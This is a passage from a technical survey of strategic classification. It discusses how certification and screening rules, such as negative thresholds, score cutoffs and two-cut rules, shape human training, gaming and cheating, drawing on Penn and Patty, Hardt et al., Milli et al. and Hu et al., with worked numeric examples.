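The lottery is therefore at least as good as the threshold, and strictly better unless all four payoffs are equal. Since its payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from certifying everyone and certifying no one, one of those two is at least as good as the lottery. If *B*₁ ≥ *B*₀ instead of *A*₁ ≥ *A*₀, a lottery that certifies a random 1% of people works the same way.

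Penn and Patty prove the theorem differently, and their proof has a gap. It assumes that if trained and untrained workers' chances of a certificate stay fixed, a designer who meets the conditions always gains when more people comply. That is false for a college that earns 1 for each untrained certificate holder and 1.1 for each trained one. Under a negative threshold, untrained workers are more likely to get a certificate, so the college would rather have more untrained workers. The theorem still holds because the lottery argument covers this college.

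Accuracy meets every condition except *A*₀ ≥ *B*₁. A designer who maximizes accuracy gains 1 from refusing an untrained worker and 0 from refusing a trained one, so once they plan to refuse most people, they want those people to be untrained. In the training example, the negative rule, which certifies scores of −1.55 or less, is 87.0% accurate only because it reduces training to 7.5%. If 15.9% of workers trained whatever the rule, the negative rule would be 79.1% accurate, compared with 84.1% for refusing everybody.

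Minimum precision meets all three conditions. A certified worker is worth 1 − *p* to the designer if trained and −*p* if untrained, and 1 − *p* is more than zero. A refused worker is worth zero either way, so the designer never gains from having more people to refuse.

An accuracy designer can also meet the conditions by adding a bonus for each trained worker. A bonus of 1, the value of a correct decision, guarantees a non-negative incentive in every population. In the training example, a bonus of about 0.02 is enough to make the positive rule better, because that rule produces over 80 points more training and is only 1.8 points less accurate.

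Penn and Patty also show that none of the conditions can be dropped. For each one, they construct an example in which only that condition fails and a negative threshold is best. All three examples use the test from the training example and costs with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so half the population complies without any incentive.

| Condition that fails | *A*₁, *A*₀, *B*₁, *B*₀ | Stakes | Best rule: certify... | Share who comply | Payoff | Best payoff without a negative threshold |
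|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A*₁ ≥ *A*₀ or *B*₁ ≥ *B*₀ | ½, 1, 0, ½ | ½ | 0.9 or less | 43% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| *A*₁ ≥ *B*₀ | ½, 0, 0, 1 | 4 | 1.52 or less | 17% | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| *A*₀ ≥ *B*₁ | 0, ½, 1, 0 | 6 | −1.3 or less | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The designer in the top row prefers the wrong decision for everyone. The designer in the middle row most wants to certify people who did not comply, and the designer in the bottom row most wants to refuse them. A designer can fail a condition without rewarding low scores. For example, a designer who maximizes accuracy always fails *A*₀ ≥ *B*₁, yet in the training example the most accurate rule is a positive threshold once the certificate is worth 5 or more.

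### One objective applied to two groups

Penn and Patty's lecture slides include populations with mean costs of 0.5 and 0.75 and stakes of 5, which can represent two groups of workers who take the same test. The most accurate rule for the low-cost group raises compliance, while the most accurate rule for the high-cost group lowers it. Both rules are about 80% accurate.

An audit that compared only accuracy would find nearly equal treatment. But a low-cost worker who trains has an 88% chance of a certificate, while a high-cost worker who trains has less than a 1% chance. The gap is 30.6 points for the low-cost group and −7.3 points for the high-cost group. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues more broadly that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. This is true here because accuracy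 measures how well the rule sorts each group after its members respond, and leaves out what the rule made them do.

The table shows what other objectives would do with the same two groups.

| Objective | Low-cost group: rule | Comply | Accuracy | High-cost group: rule | Comply | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.2 or more | 85% | 81% | −1.4 or less | 13% | 80% |
| Minimum precision of 50% | 0.04 or more | 89% | 80% | 0.13 or more | 85% | 77% |
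| Compliance | 0.5 or more | 92% | 69% | 0.5 or more | 88% | 69% |

Switching the objective from accuracy to a minimum precision of one half lowers the high-cost group's accuracy by about 3 points and raises its compliance from 13% to 85%. The two groups still face slightly different pass marks, and only the compliance objective gives them the same one.

In their summary of *Classification algorithms and social outcomes* for the *American Journal of Political Science*, Penn and Patty conclude that accuracy is not a neutral aim and can widen inequality even when the data are very good. They describe incentives as aligned when people in different groups face similar ones. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* uses a weaker definition, which requires only that no group comply less than it would without the rule. The accuracy rules fail both definitions. The minimum-precision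 rules meet the weaker one and nearly meet the other, with gaps of 34.7 and 35.9 points.

### Whether the objective or the method is at fault

Part of Penn's objection to negative thresholds is that better candidates should not lose out to worse ones, and that a designer with a seemingly neutral goal should not push people into bad choices. A critic could take this as a reason to distrust the whole approach, since the negative rule appears only when the designer anticipates how people will respond and commits to a rule in advance.

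In reply, the same method with a different objective never produces such a rule. Penn and Patty's theorem supports this, as does the training example, where a small bonus changes the answer. Anticipating people's response also lets the compliance designer raise training to 98%. But people who build classifiers usually aim for accuracy, so the objection does apply to ordinary practice, and a designer has to choose a different objective deliberately.

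A licensing body that keeps accuracy as its objective can ban negative thresholds to stop its rule from discouraging training, but a better objective can also encourage training. The ban works well in the training example. It works badly when only 6.7% of workers would train unprompted and the certificate is worth 4. The most accurate rule still allowed is then to refuse everybody, which is 93.3% accurate and leaves training at 6.7%. A body that required a precision of at least one half would instead certify scores of about 0.11 or more. That rule would be only 79% accurate, but 91% of workers would train.

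A safe objective can still be a poor one. The theorem allows rules that give no incentive at all. In the training example, a body that demanded 99.5% precision would set its cut above 7 and certify practically nobody. The theorem's conditions also leave out workers' costs. Under the compliance objective, workers are worse off on average than under the cut of −0.26, because they train more and pass less often.

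Penn and Patty's slides give a case where an objective that sounds worse is better for everyone being classified. The test is almost perfect, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the stakes are 2, and the costs of complying have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A designer that maximizes accuracy sets the cut at 0.462, and 98% comply. A second designer also gains an extra 0.5 from every refusal, whether or not the person complied, and it sets a more lenient cut of 0.125. It benefits from having more untrained people to refuse, so it makes not training more attractive by certifying about 11% of those who do not train. Compliance falls to 96%. Trained people still almost always pass, and untrained people now sometimes pass, so nobody who takes the test is worse off. In the licensing setting, the harm would fall on employers and clients, because about 4 applicants in 1,000 would hold a certificate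 without having trained.

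## The best rule when people can only change their scores

In the training example, workers respond to the rule by training. Now suppose that each worker has already either trained or not when the licensing body announces its rule, and can only manipulate their marks. This is the classical version of the problem, in which the choice of rule doesn't affect who deserves a certificate.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), which is mainly about rules that accept people with some probability, includes a simple case. The people who deserve to pass are those with a score of 50 or more, so a cut at 50 would make no mistakes if nobody gamed it. If people are willing to raise their scores by at most 2 points, a published cut of 52 also makes no mistakes, because only those who start at 50 or above will reach it. The designer raises the cut by the most that people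 will raise their scores. Deserving people who start below 52 are worse off, because they now have to raise their scores to pass. Finding the best rule is harder when people can change many features instead of one score.

### The Jury and the Contestant

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between a Jury, which designs the rule, and a Contestant, who represents everyone the Jury will judge. In their opening example, children from homes with more books do better at school, so the number of books ought to help an admissions office pick good students. But once parents know that the number counts, they can buy books that nobody reads.

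Each person starts at a point *x*, which represents a combination of features. The true label *h*(*x*) is +1 if people who start there deserve acceptance and −1 if they do not. The Jury publishes a rule *f* that accepts some points (+1) and rejects the others (−1). The Contestant sees the rule and may stay at *x* or move to another point, ending at *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). The Jury's payoff is the share of people for whom *f*(*y*) equals *h*(*x*). Since the label depends on the starting point, moving never makes anyone more deserving.

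The Contestant's payoff is *f*(*y*) minus the cost of moving to *y*. Since *f* is +1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal, acceptance is worth 2 more than refusal. A person the rule would refuse therefore moves to the accepted point with the lowest cost if that cost is less than 2, and otherwise stays put. Hardt and colleagues define the strategic maximum as the highest accuracy any rule can reach when people respond this way.

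*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models spam filtering as a game in which an email provider publishes a filter and senders then rewrite their messages in response. All the senders, honest and dishonest, are treated as one player, whose cost grows with the squared distance between the original and rewritten messages. Small changes add very little to this cost, so messages generally shift a little in the direction of the filter's weights. The provider looks for the weights that perform best after this shift.

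Such nested optimisation problems are hard in general, even when everything in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer therefore use a method that finds a local optimum. Hardt and colleagues instead look for costs under which the Jury can come close to the best rule, and they measure accuracy on the whole population, not only on the training sample.

### A price for every point

Suppose that every point has a price, and that moving costs the difference in price, or nothing if the new point is cheaper. Going from 50 books to 100 then costs the price of 50 books. Hardt and colleagues call costs of this kind separable. Their definition is slightly wider:

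*c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)},

where *c*₁ values what a person already has and *c*₂ prices what the person moves to. They also require that staying put is free.

Under separable costs, who gets in depends only on *s*, the lowest value of *c*₂ among the points the rule accepts. A person gets in when *c*₁(*x*) is more than *s* − 2. A rule that accepts every point with *c*₂ of at least *s* therefore lets in the same people, so the Jury loses nothing by switching to it and only has to choose *s*.

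To choose it, the Jury needs to know the costs and needs a sample of people whose original features and true labels it knows. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. For each person in the sample, find the highest cut that the person could afford to reach. This is the value of the person's own features plus 2, or the nearest available price below that.
2. For each of these cuts, work out which people in the sample would get in, and count how many of these decisions disagree with the true labels.
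3. Publish the cut with the fewest mistakes, or refuse everybody if that does better.

With *m* people in the sample, there are only *m* + 1 candidates to compare. Hardt and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, the published rule is very likely to come within any chosen margin of the strategic maximum. By their formula, about 400,000 examples guarantee a margin of 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. This is the worst case, and a search for a single cut usually needs far fewer.

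The method works even when the true labels follow a pattern too complicated for any efficient algorithm to learn. The Jury can ignore the complications because no rule can separate two people whose starting features have the same value. If one of them can be accepted by moving to some point, the other can move there at the same cost.

A rule can come close to the strategic maximum and still be inaccurate. The rule sorts people by how hard their features are to obtain, so it works well only if deserving people tend to start with features that are hard to obtain. The number of books in a home may predict success well, but if books are cheap compared with the value of a school place, even the best rule can make little use of that number.

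### Costs that do not reduce to a price

Hardt and colleagues extend their method to problems where people can choose the least costly of *k* routes, each with its own cost function. The rule then has *k* thresholds, and a point must clear all of them. The running time grows as *m* to the power *k*, where *m* is the number of examples, so 1,000 examples and three routes take about a billion steps. On a finite set of points, this form can represent any costs, but it may need as many routes as there are pairs of points.

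They also prove that the general problem is hard. Suppose the cost is a metric, so that, like a distance, it is the same in both directions and a detour never costs less than the direct route. Finding the strategic maximum to within a small margin is then NP-hard, even if the Jury knows everyone's label, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. The margin in the theorem shrinks as the population grows, which leaves open whether an efficient algorithm could always get within, say, five points.

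The proof translates a standard logic puzzle into a classification problem. The puzzle is to decide whether one can pick a statement from each of many lists so that no two contradict each other. In the translation, each person can reach only certain neighbouring points. Some people represent pairs of lists, and the Jury wants to accept them. It can do so by accepting a point that represents two compatible statements, one from each list. But each such point also lets in the people who represent those two statements, whom the Jury wants to refuse. Accepting points benefits the Jury only if it can keep reusing the same few statements, one per list. If the puzzle has no solution, the Jury can do no better than refuse everybody.

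A designer might instead settle for a rule that she cannot improve by changing its decision at any single point. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding such a rule is PLS-hard, which puts it among the local search problems that probably have no efficient solution. Both hardness results describe the worst case, which does not arise when the designer has only a few features and a sensible measure of the effort needed to change each one.

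### A test on spam

Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 7,076 short reviews, known as tips, from the Brazilian social network Apontador, half of which were spam. They used the 15 of the 60 recorded features that best distinguished spam from genuine tips, and rescaled each to have a standard deviation of 1.

The costs represent the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a message. Seven features, including the numbers of web links and phone numbers, cost 1 per unit to reduce, because a spam message needs them. Four, including the number of followers, cost 1 per unit to increase. The other four, including the numbers of words and capital letters, cost only 0.1 per unit to increase. Hardt and colleagues describe these values as rather arbitrary.

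They compared their rule with a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores gaming. The standard classifier would have done very badly if the assumed costs had been exactly right, so they made the comparison harder for their own method. They gave the algorithm the wrong cost for changing each feature, and in one test the vector of assumed costs was about 23 degrees away from the true one. They also added a squared-distance term to the true costs, which a fixed cost per feature cannot represent, and varied how far spammers would go. Their rule was more accurate than the standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost errors were significant.

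A mixture of the two did even better over a wide range of conditions. Hardt and colleagues treated the standard classifier's output as an extra feature that is hard to fake, and gave it some weight in the assumed cost function. At full weight, the result is the standard classifier with its cutoff moved. An organisation that already has a classifier can therefore start by moving its cutoff.

The tips and labels were real, but a formula produced the spammers' responses. The experiment shows that the method tolerates moderate errors in the costs when people respond as the model assumes, but it does not test whether actual spammers respond that way.

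### A threshold for a different reason

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, describe people more simply, by their outcome likelihood. This is the probability that someone with their features deserves acceptance, such as the chance that a borrower with a given record will repay. The paper assumes that the cost of changing features depends only on this likelihood. Raising it costs more the larger the increase, while lowering it is free because, as they put it, it is harder to pay back loans than to go bankrupt. They call such costs outcome-monotonic.

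They then prove that every rule is equivalent to a cut on the likelihood. Under any rule, anyone who has to move will move to the lowest likelihood that the rule accepts, since going higher would cost more. The rule therefore accepts the people for whom reaching that point is worth the cost, and a cut there would accept the same people at the same cost.

The earlier argument for thresholds used the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which a cut beats a band of scores because it makes better use of the evidence. Here the band is no worse than the cut, because people can move into it. Suppose a designer accepts only likelihoods from 0.5 to 0.6. With a fixed population, this rule would reject all the best candidates. When people can change their scores, those above 0.6 move down into the band without effort, and those below 0.5 move up to 0.5 if acceptance is worth the effort, so the rule accepts exactly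 the people whom a cut at 0.5 would accept.

This result assumes that people can freely swap one set of features for another of equal likelihood. Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan (2018) point out in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* that students cannot do this. A test-preparation course may raise a student's exam score, but students cannot change last year's grades or trade a worse extracurricular record for a better exam score. Where such limits matter, the best rule may treat two equally predictive features differently, and a single number no longer describes what people can do.

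### What a higher cut costs

The most accurate cut on the likelihood is 0.5 in an ordinary classification problem, and Milli and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.5 when people can change their scores. If the cost of changing a score rises smoothly, the most accurate cut is the highest one that someone who starts at 0.5 would still find worth reaching.

They also prove that raising the cut never lowers the social burden, which is the average cost to a deserving person of getting in. That cost is zero for someone who already clears the cut, and the average includes people who would decide that getting in is not worth the cost. Whenever a designer improves on the accuracy of the ordinary cut, the social burden goes up.

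For example, suppose that likelihoods are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that acceptance is worth 1, and that raising the likelihood by *d* costs 4*d*. Nobody will raise their likelihood by more than 0.25. Half the population deserves acceptance whatever the designer does.

| Cut | Who gets in: starting likelihood above | Accuracy | Deserving people refused | Social burden | Average payoff of deserving people |
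|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 68.75% | 6.25% | 0.167 | 0.854 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 72.75% | 12.25% | 0.288 | 0.769 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 0.5625 | 0.604 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 72.75% | 42.25% | 0.972 | 0.394 |

A cut of 0.75 is the most accurate, and it restores the 75% accuracy that the designer would get if nobody could change their score. It admits the same people as a cut of 0.5 would without gaming, but those who start between 0.5 and 0.75 now have to raise their scores to get in. The social burden is more than three times what it was at 0.5.

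Cuts above 0.75 are worse for everyone. Between 0.5 and 0.75, raising the cut improves accuracy but puts a greater burden on people. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 brings nearly two thirds of the possible gain in accuracy for less than a third of the extra burden. Milli and colleagues argue that many designers should choose a cut somewhere between 0.5 and 0.75. An aid organisation deciding whom to help after a disaster, for instance, must avoid wasting supplies on people who exaggerate their need, but the people in real need are the least able to spend effort on proving it.

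Unlike the licensing body in the training example, the designer is not tempted to be lenient after setting the best cut. At a cut of 0.75, the people who climbed to it started between 0.5 and 0.75, so they are 62.5% likely to be deserving on average. The people refused started below 0.5. The designer therefore still wants to accept the first group and refuse the second, which makes the best committed rule a no-commitment equilibrium as well. Milli and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, these equilibria form a range of cuts with the committed rule at the top. In the example, the range runs from 0.625 to 0.75. The lowest of these cuts is 73.4% accurate with a burden of 0.326, so commitment adds at most 1.6 points of accuracy.

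When climbing costs less, the designer has to move the cut further up. If a climb of *d* costs 2*d*, people are willing to climb up to 0.5, and the best cut is 1, the top of the scale. Accuracy is still 75%, but the cut can't go any higher. At a cost of 1.5*d*, a cut of 1 lets in everyone who starts above a third, and accuracy falls to 72.2%. At a cost of *d* or less, everyone is willing to climb to any cut, so no rule is better than tossing a coin, however well the score predicted before people had a reason to change it.

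At the other extreme, where a climb of *d* costs 100*d*, hardly anyone moves and the best cut is 0.51. The social burden is still 4.4, more than four times what acceptance is worth, because it counts the cost of climbs that nobody would make. Milli and colleagues chose this measure because it does not depend on how people actually respond, and they show that accuracy and the welfare of deserving people still conflict when welfare is measured by people's actual payoffs. The burden is a sound way to compare two cuts for the same people, but a poor way to compare people whose costs are very different.

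### Credit scores

Milli and colleagues also ask who bears the burden, using 301,536 American credit scores rescaled from 0 to 100. They count a borrower as having defaulted after being at least 90 days late on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. The likelihood of repayment rises with the score, so a score cutoff is also a likelihood cutoff. Lenders typically require a score of 58 for their best rates.

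Among borrowers who repaid, a larger share of Black borrowers than of white borrowers fell below any given score. Suppose that every point is equally hard to gain and that a lender raises its cutoff from 58 to 62 to allow for gaming. A reliable borrower at 50 now has to gain 12 points instead of 8, one at 60 has to gain 2 instead of none, and one at 65 is unaffected. Since a larger share of reliable Black borrowers have low scores, the average increase is larger for them. Milli and colleagues found that the gap in burden between the groups grew steadily with the cutoff, however hard they assumed points were to gain, and grew faster when points were harder to gain.

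Unequal costs widen the gap in burden between groups. If two groups have the same scores but each point costs one group κ times as much, the gap is (κ − 1) times the burden on the lower-cost group, so it rises whenever that burden does. In the example above, with κ at 2, the gap is 0.167 at a cut of 0.5 and 0.5625 at a cut of 0.75. Milli and colleagues think it plausible that Black borrowers face higher costs, because one way to reduce debt is to earn more and the wage gap makes that harder.

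The scores and repayment records are real, but the cost per point is an assumption, and no lender in the data changed its cut. The study shows who would have to raise their scores the most, but not how many people would raise them. One possible remedy is to set different cuts for different groups. In an experiment on credit scores with a quadratic cost, *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) found that group-specific cuts could leave a smaller gap in burden than a single cut.

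### One cut for two groups

Designers can seldom set different standards for different groups, especially where the law protects those groups. Hu and colleagues study a single rule applied to two groups that differ in how hard it is for their members to raise their scores. Any given increase is no harder for group A than for group B. In each group, everyone above a certain score deserves acceptance. This true threshold may be lower for group B, since the same ability can show up as a lower score in a disadvantaged group.

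If the designer faced only group A, it could avoid all mistakes by setting the cut at the highest score that a borderline member of A can reach. It could do the same for group B alone, with a lower or equal cut because B's members cannot raise their scores as far. Every reasonable cut for the mixed population lies between these two. Such a cut accepts some undeserving members of A and refuses some deserving members of B, and moving it only changes how many there are of each. Hardt and colleagues' result that the Jury can undo the effects of gaming depends on everybody finding it equally hard to change their scores.

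Which group bears the mistakes depends on how the cost of raising a score changes from one point to the next. Hu and colleagues work out the case where scores are spread evenly, the groups are equally large, both kinds of mistake matter equally, and B's costs are a fixed multiple of A's. The best cut is the one that suits group B if each further point costs less than the last, and the one that suits group A if each costs more. If every point costs the same, all the cuts between those two are equally good for the designer, though not for the candidates.

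With several features and linear costs, people put all their effort into the feature that adds most to their weighted total per unit of cost. The rule of Hardt and colleagues weights each feature in proportion to its cost, so every feature adds the same amount per unit of cost. When two groups have different costs, one rule can match both only if the groups' costs are proportional to each other.

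Hu and colleagues prove that both groups can end up worse off when a designer pays part of group B's costs to close the gap. In their main example, the true thresholds are 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B, and costs rise roughly with the square root of the score.

| | No subsidy | Subsidy of 44% of group B's costs |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Undeserving members of A who get in | those from 0.272 to 0.4 | none |
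| Deserving members of B whom the rule refuses | none | those from 0.3 to 0.348 |
| Mistakes, as a share of all candidates | 6.4% | 2.4% |

The subsidy lets deserving members of group B raise their scores further, so the designer can raise the cutoff far enough to keep out the undeserving members of group A. But the higher cutoff hurts group B more than the subsidy helps. A member of B who starts at 0.36 used to pay 0.37 to get in and now pays 0.93, even after the subsidy. Members of B who start between 0.3 and 0.348 no longer get in. Group A also loses, because its members face the higher cutoff without a subsidy, so only the designer gains.

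Hu and colleagues show that this can happen but not that it usually does, and the harm can be tiny. In another of their examples, with linear costs and a designer who considers a wrongful refusal twice as bad as a wrongful acceptance, the best subsidy is only 0.6% of group B's costs. The cut rises from 0.550 to 0.552, and the cost to a member of B who starts at 0.4 rises from 0.600 to 0.602. They add that a designer can avoid the problem by continuing to classify people as it did before the subsidy. They also construct cases in which the designer and both groups would all prefer that nobody could change their scores.

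### Which way the cut moves

When people can change only their scores, the designer never gains by setting the cut below the ordinary one. Everyone's score rises, so the designer raises the cut to match and can at best sort people as well as if nobody had changed their score. Any gain in accuracy over the ordinary cut leaves deserving people worse off.

When people can change what they do, the best cut can be above or below the Bayes cut. In the training example, the best positive cut is above it if most workers train and below it if most do not. Accuracy need not conflict with the interests of deserving workers. Lowering the cut from 2.17, which the body chose from its first survey, to −0.26 makes its decisions more accurate, more than doubles the number of trained workers, and gives about 90% of them a certificate.

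Podimata describes models that draw this line feature by feature. Some features are causal, meaning that changing them changes what a person deserves, and others are only proxies. A designer who confuses the two can move the cut the wrong way. Suppose the licensing body launches its certificate with a cut of 2.17, and 6.2% of applicants pass instead of the 3.2% its survey implied, because more workers have trained. If the body blames memorised answers and raises the cut to 3, the share of workers who train falls from 44% to 20%. Accuracy still rises from 60.5% to 80%, because the body now refuses nearly everybody and most of them are untrained. Checking its decisions would therefore seem to confirm its mistaken belief about cheating.

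## The best rule when people can imitate compliance

The models so far let workers respond to the certificate by training or by changing their scores, but none let them choose between the two. Most real tests offer that choice, because a candidate can learn the trade or memorise past papers, which takes less effort and also raises the mark. Penn and Patty add the second option to their model and call it cheating.

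### Training, memorising or neither

A worker whose cost of training is *c* can now memorise past papers at a cost of κ*c*, where κ is between 0 and 1 and is the same for everybody. The designer counts a worker who memorised as untrained. Training, memorising and doing nothing each have their own distribution of scores. A higher score is always stronger evidence of training over memorising, and of memorising over doing nothing.

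In the model, a person's cost of cheating must vary with their cost of training. If cheating cost everyone the same, either everyone would prefer it to doing nothing or no one would, so the model could not have some people training, some cheating and some doing nothing.

Write *T*, *M* and *N* for the chance of a certificate after training, memorising and doing neither. With *r* for the stakes, as before, comparing expected payoffs two at a time gives three conditions:

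- Training beats doing nothing when *c* ≤ *r* × (*T* − *N*).
- Training beats memorising when *c* ≤ *r* × (*T* − *M*)/(1 − κ).
- Memorising beats doing nothing when *c* ≤ *r* × (*M* − *N*)/κ.

Workers with low costs therefore train, and those with high costs do nothing. The memorisers are in between, with costs from *r* × (*T* − *M*)/(1 − κ) to *r* × (*M* − *N*)/κ. That range is empty, and nobody cheats, when

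*M* − *N* ≤ κ × (*T* − *N*).

Under a rule that rewards training, this means that memorising brings a share of the benefit no larger than the share of the effort it takes. Penn and Patty divide both sides by *T* − *N* but do not mention that this reverses the inequality when the incentive gap is negative.

Suppose that in the training example memorisers average 0.5 on the test and κ is 0.4. The table shows what happens if the licensing body keeps its cut at −0.26.

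| | Chance of a certificate | Cost of training | Share of workers | Share if nobody could memorise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 89.6% | up to 0.80 | 72.5% | 91.1% |
| Memorise | 77.6% | 0.80 to 1.74 | 26.8% | – |
| Neither | 60.3% | above 1.74 | 0.7% | 8.9% |

Memorising brings 59% of the benefit of training for 40% of the effort. When workers can memorise, accuracy falls from 85.2% to 71.2%. Penn and Patty distinguish two reasons for this. Some workers who would have trained now memorise instead, and untrained workers are harder to identify because most of them have prepared for the test.

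The body can respond by raising the cut. The most accurate ordinary pass mark moves from −0.26 to about 0.04, where accuracy is 75.8%. A body maximising training would move its cut from 0.5 to 0.75, the score that trained and memorising workers are equally likely to get. This raises the share who train from 94.0% to 94.9%. The negative rule, which certifies scores of −1.55 or less, is still 87.0% accurate, because workers have no reason to memorise past papers when low scores are certified. Its lead in accuracy over the best ordinary pass mark grows from 1.8 points to 11.

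### Why the best rule has at most two cuts

With three behaviours, the best rule may no longer be a single threshold. Penn and Patty prove that it is either a threshold or a two-cut rule if the three score distributions share an exponential form. This means that each density can be written as

*h*(*s*) × *e* to the power *a* + *b* × *t*(*s*),

where *h* and *t* are the same for all three behaviours, *t* always moves in one direction as the score rises, and only the numbers *a* and *b* differ. Normal distributions with the same spread fit this form, but normal distributions with different spreads do not. The result holds whatever values the designer puts on the four cells of the confusion matrix.

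The proof starts like the one for two behaviours. Suppose the body slightly raises the chance of a certificate for people who score *s*. It certifies more people with that score, and it also changes the behaviour of two sets of workers: those who are nearly indifferent between training and memorising, and those who are nearly indifferent between memorising and doing nothing. Each effect is proportional to how common the score is in one of the three groups, so the total is

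*W*(*s*) = *X* × *g*₁(*s*) + *Y* × *g*ₘ(*s*) + *Z* × *g*₀(*s*),

where *g*ₘ measures how common the score is among memorisers. The weights *X*, *Y* and *Z* depend on the rule as a whole but are the same at every score. The best rule certifies where *W* is positive and refuses where it is negative, so its cuts are the scores at which *W* crosses zero.

To count the crossings, divide *W* by *g*₀, which is never zero. If trained workers average 2 on the test, memorisers 1.75 and the rest 0, all with a standard deviation of 1, the result is

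*X* × *e* to the power (2*s* − 2) + *Y* × *e* to the power (1.75*s* − 1.53) + *Z*.

This curve can turn only where the slopes of its two exponentials cancel. The ratio of those slopes is an exponential in *s*, so it takes the required value at most once. The curve therefore has at most one turning point and crosses zero at most twice.

The printed formulas for the weights contain errors, but these don't affect the argument, which only requires the weights to be constant. The proof also treats every case in which nobody cheats as if cheating were impossible, and so concludes that the best rule in those cases is a single threshold. This overlooks rules that only just deter cheating. A single threshold with the same incentive gap as one of these rules could be more accurate in the two-behaviour model but tempt people to cheat, so the best rule might have two thresholds. The theorem still holds,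 because the requirement to deter cheating only adds another weighted sum of the same three densities.

The exponential form limits how many separate bands of scores the best rule can certify. Suppose each score is plotted as a point, with *g*ₘ/*g*₀ on the horizontal axis and *g*₁/*g*₀ on the vertical axis. As the score rises, the point moves up and to the right. The points where *W* is zero form a straight line. Under the exponential form, the path is a power curve, which bends only one way and so meets a line at most twice. Without that form, the path can cross the line repeatedly, and the best rule may certify several separate bands. Penn and Patty acknowledge this possibility and leave it aside.

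The rule can have more cuts when there are more behaviours, since a sum of four exponentials can cross zero three times. According to Penn, a 2026 version of the paper covers any number of behaviours.

### Refusing only the middle scores

Penn and Patty give two examples in which a two-cut rule is more accurate than any threshold. In the first, the stakes are 3, costs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and cheating costs 40% as much as complying. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average 2 for people who comply, 1.75 for people who cheat and 0 for the rest, so cheating is hard to detect.

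The most accurate threshold certifies scores of 1.11 or more. The two-cut rule refuses people who score between −0.04 and 1.28 and certifies everybody else, including those with the lowest scores.

| | Certify 1.11 or more | Refuse only −0.04 to 1.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reward if one complies | 81.3% | 78.5% |
| Chance if one cheats | 73.9% | 71.8% |
| Chance if one does neither | 13.4% | 58.4% |
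| Share who comply | 64.5% | 63.2% |
| Share who cheat | 35.5% | 20.9% |
| Share who do neither | under 0.1% | 15.9% |
| Accuracy | 61.7% | 62.1% |

Penn and Patty report accuracies of 61% and 62%, but the unrounded gain is 0.4 points.

The rule draws people away from cheating by making it more attractive to do nothing. Under the two-cut rule, the weights in *W* are *X* = 1.58, *Y* = −1.40 and *Z* = 0.08. Nearly everyone with a very low score has done nothing, so *Z* determines whether to certify them. Certifying them is an error, which contributes −0.16 to *Z*, but it also encourages cheaters to do nothing instead, which contributes +0.24. The second contribution is positive because the rule correctly refuses 42% of people who do nothing and only 28% of cheaters.

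### Certifying only the middle scores

The second example keeps the training example's costs, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and its certificate value of 4. The test is more informative. Trained workers score 2 on average, cheaters 1.5 and everyone else 0, again with a standard deviation of 1. Cheating costs 60% as much as training.

| | Certify −1.5 or less | Certify only 0.85 to 1.08 |
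|---|---|---|
| Chance of a certificate if trained | under 0.1% | 5.4% |
| Chance if one cheats | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Chance if one does neither | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| Share who train | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| Share who cheat | 0% | 17.4% |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 88.1% |

Penn and Patty put the share who cheat at 18% and the accuracies at 87% and 88%. The gain is 0.6 points.

Both rules are accurate because they discourage training and then refuse nearly everybody. The negative threshold discourages training by rewarding workers who do nothing, and the narrow band does it by rewarding workers who cheat. Cheating costs 60% as much as training, but the workers who switch have training costs close to zero, so the two cost them almost the same and a slightly higher chance of a certificate is enough to make them cheat. For example, a worker with a training cost of −0.2 enjoys training slightly. For this worker,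 training is worth 0.2 plus 4 times 5.4%, or 0.41, and cheating is worth 0.12 plus 4 times 7.9%, or 0.44, so the worker cheats.

That calculation makes the questionable assumption that a worker who enjoys training also enjoys memorising past papers, 60% as much, because it sets the cost of cheating at κ*c*. More than half of the cheaters in this example are such workers, who would have trained if there had been no certificate. If they got no pleasure from cheating, fewer of them would switch to it, and the band would be only 83.8% accurate, compared with 84.1% for refusing everybody. The negative threshold would still be 87.5% accurate.

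### Whether the gain justifies the rule

Penn and Patty found both two-cut rules by numerical search. They checked that each rule beats every single threshold but did not prove that its cuts are the best possible. Together with their theorem, the check implies that the best rule in each example has two cuts.

Gains of 0.4 and 0.6 points are too small to justify using these rules. In the first example, the gain disappears if the designer takes the cost of cheating κ to be 0.4 when it is really 0.3. The same two-cut rule is then 60.3% accurate, and the same threshold is 60.6% accurate. The two-cut rule is also easy to exploit, since it gives a certificate to anyone who hands in a blank paper. The gain would disappear if about 1 applicant in 100 handed one in without preparing, instead of attempting the test.

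The designer could achieve much more by improving the test than by adding a second cut. If nobody could cheat in the first example, an ordinary pass mark would be about 94% accurate, so cheating lowers accuracy by over 30 percentage points, and the two-cut rule recovers less than half a point of that. If new questions each year lowered the cheaters' average from 1.75 to 1.5, the ordinary pass mark of 1.11 would be 71.6% accurate.

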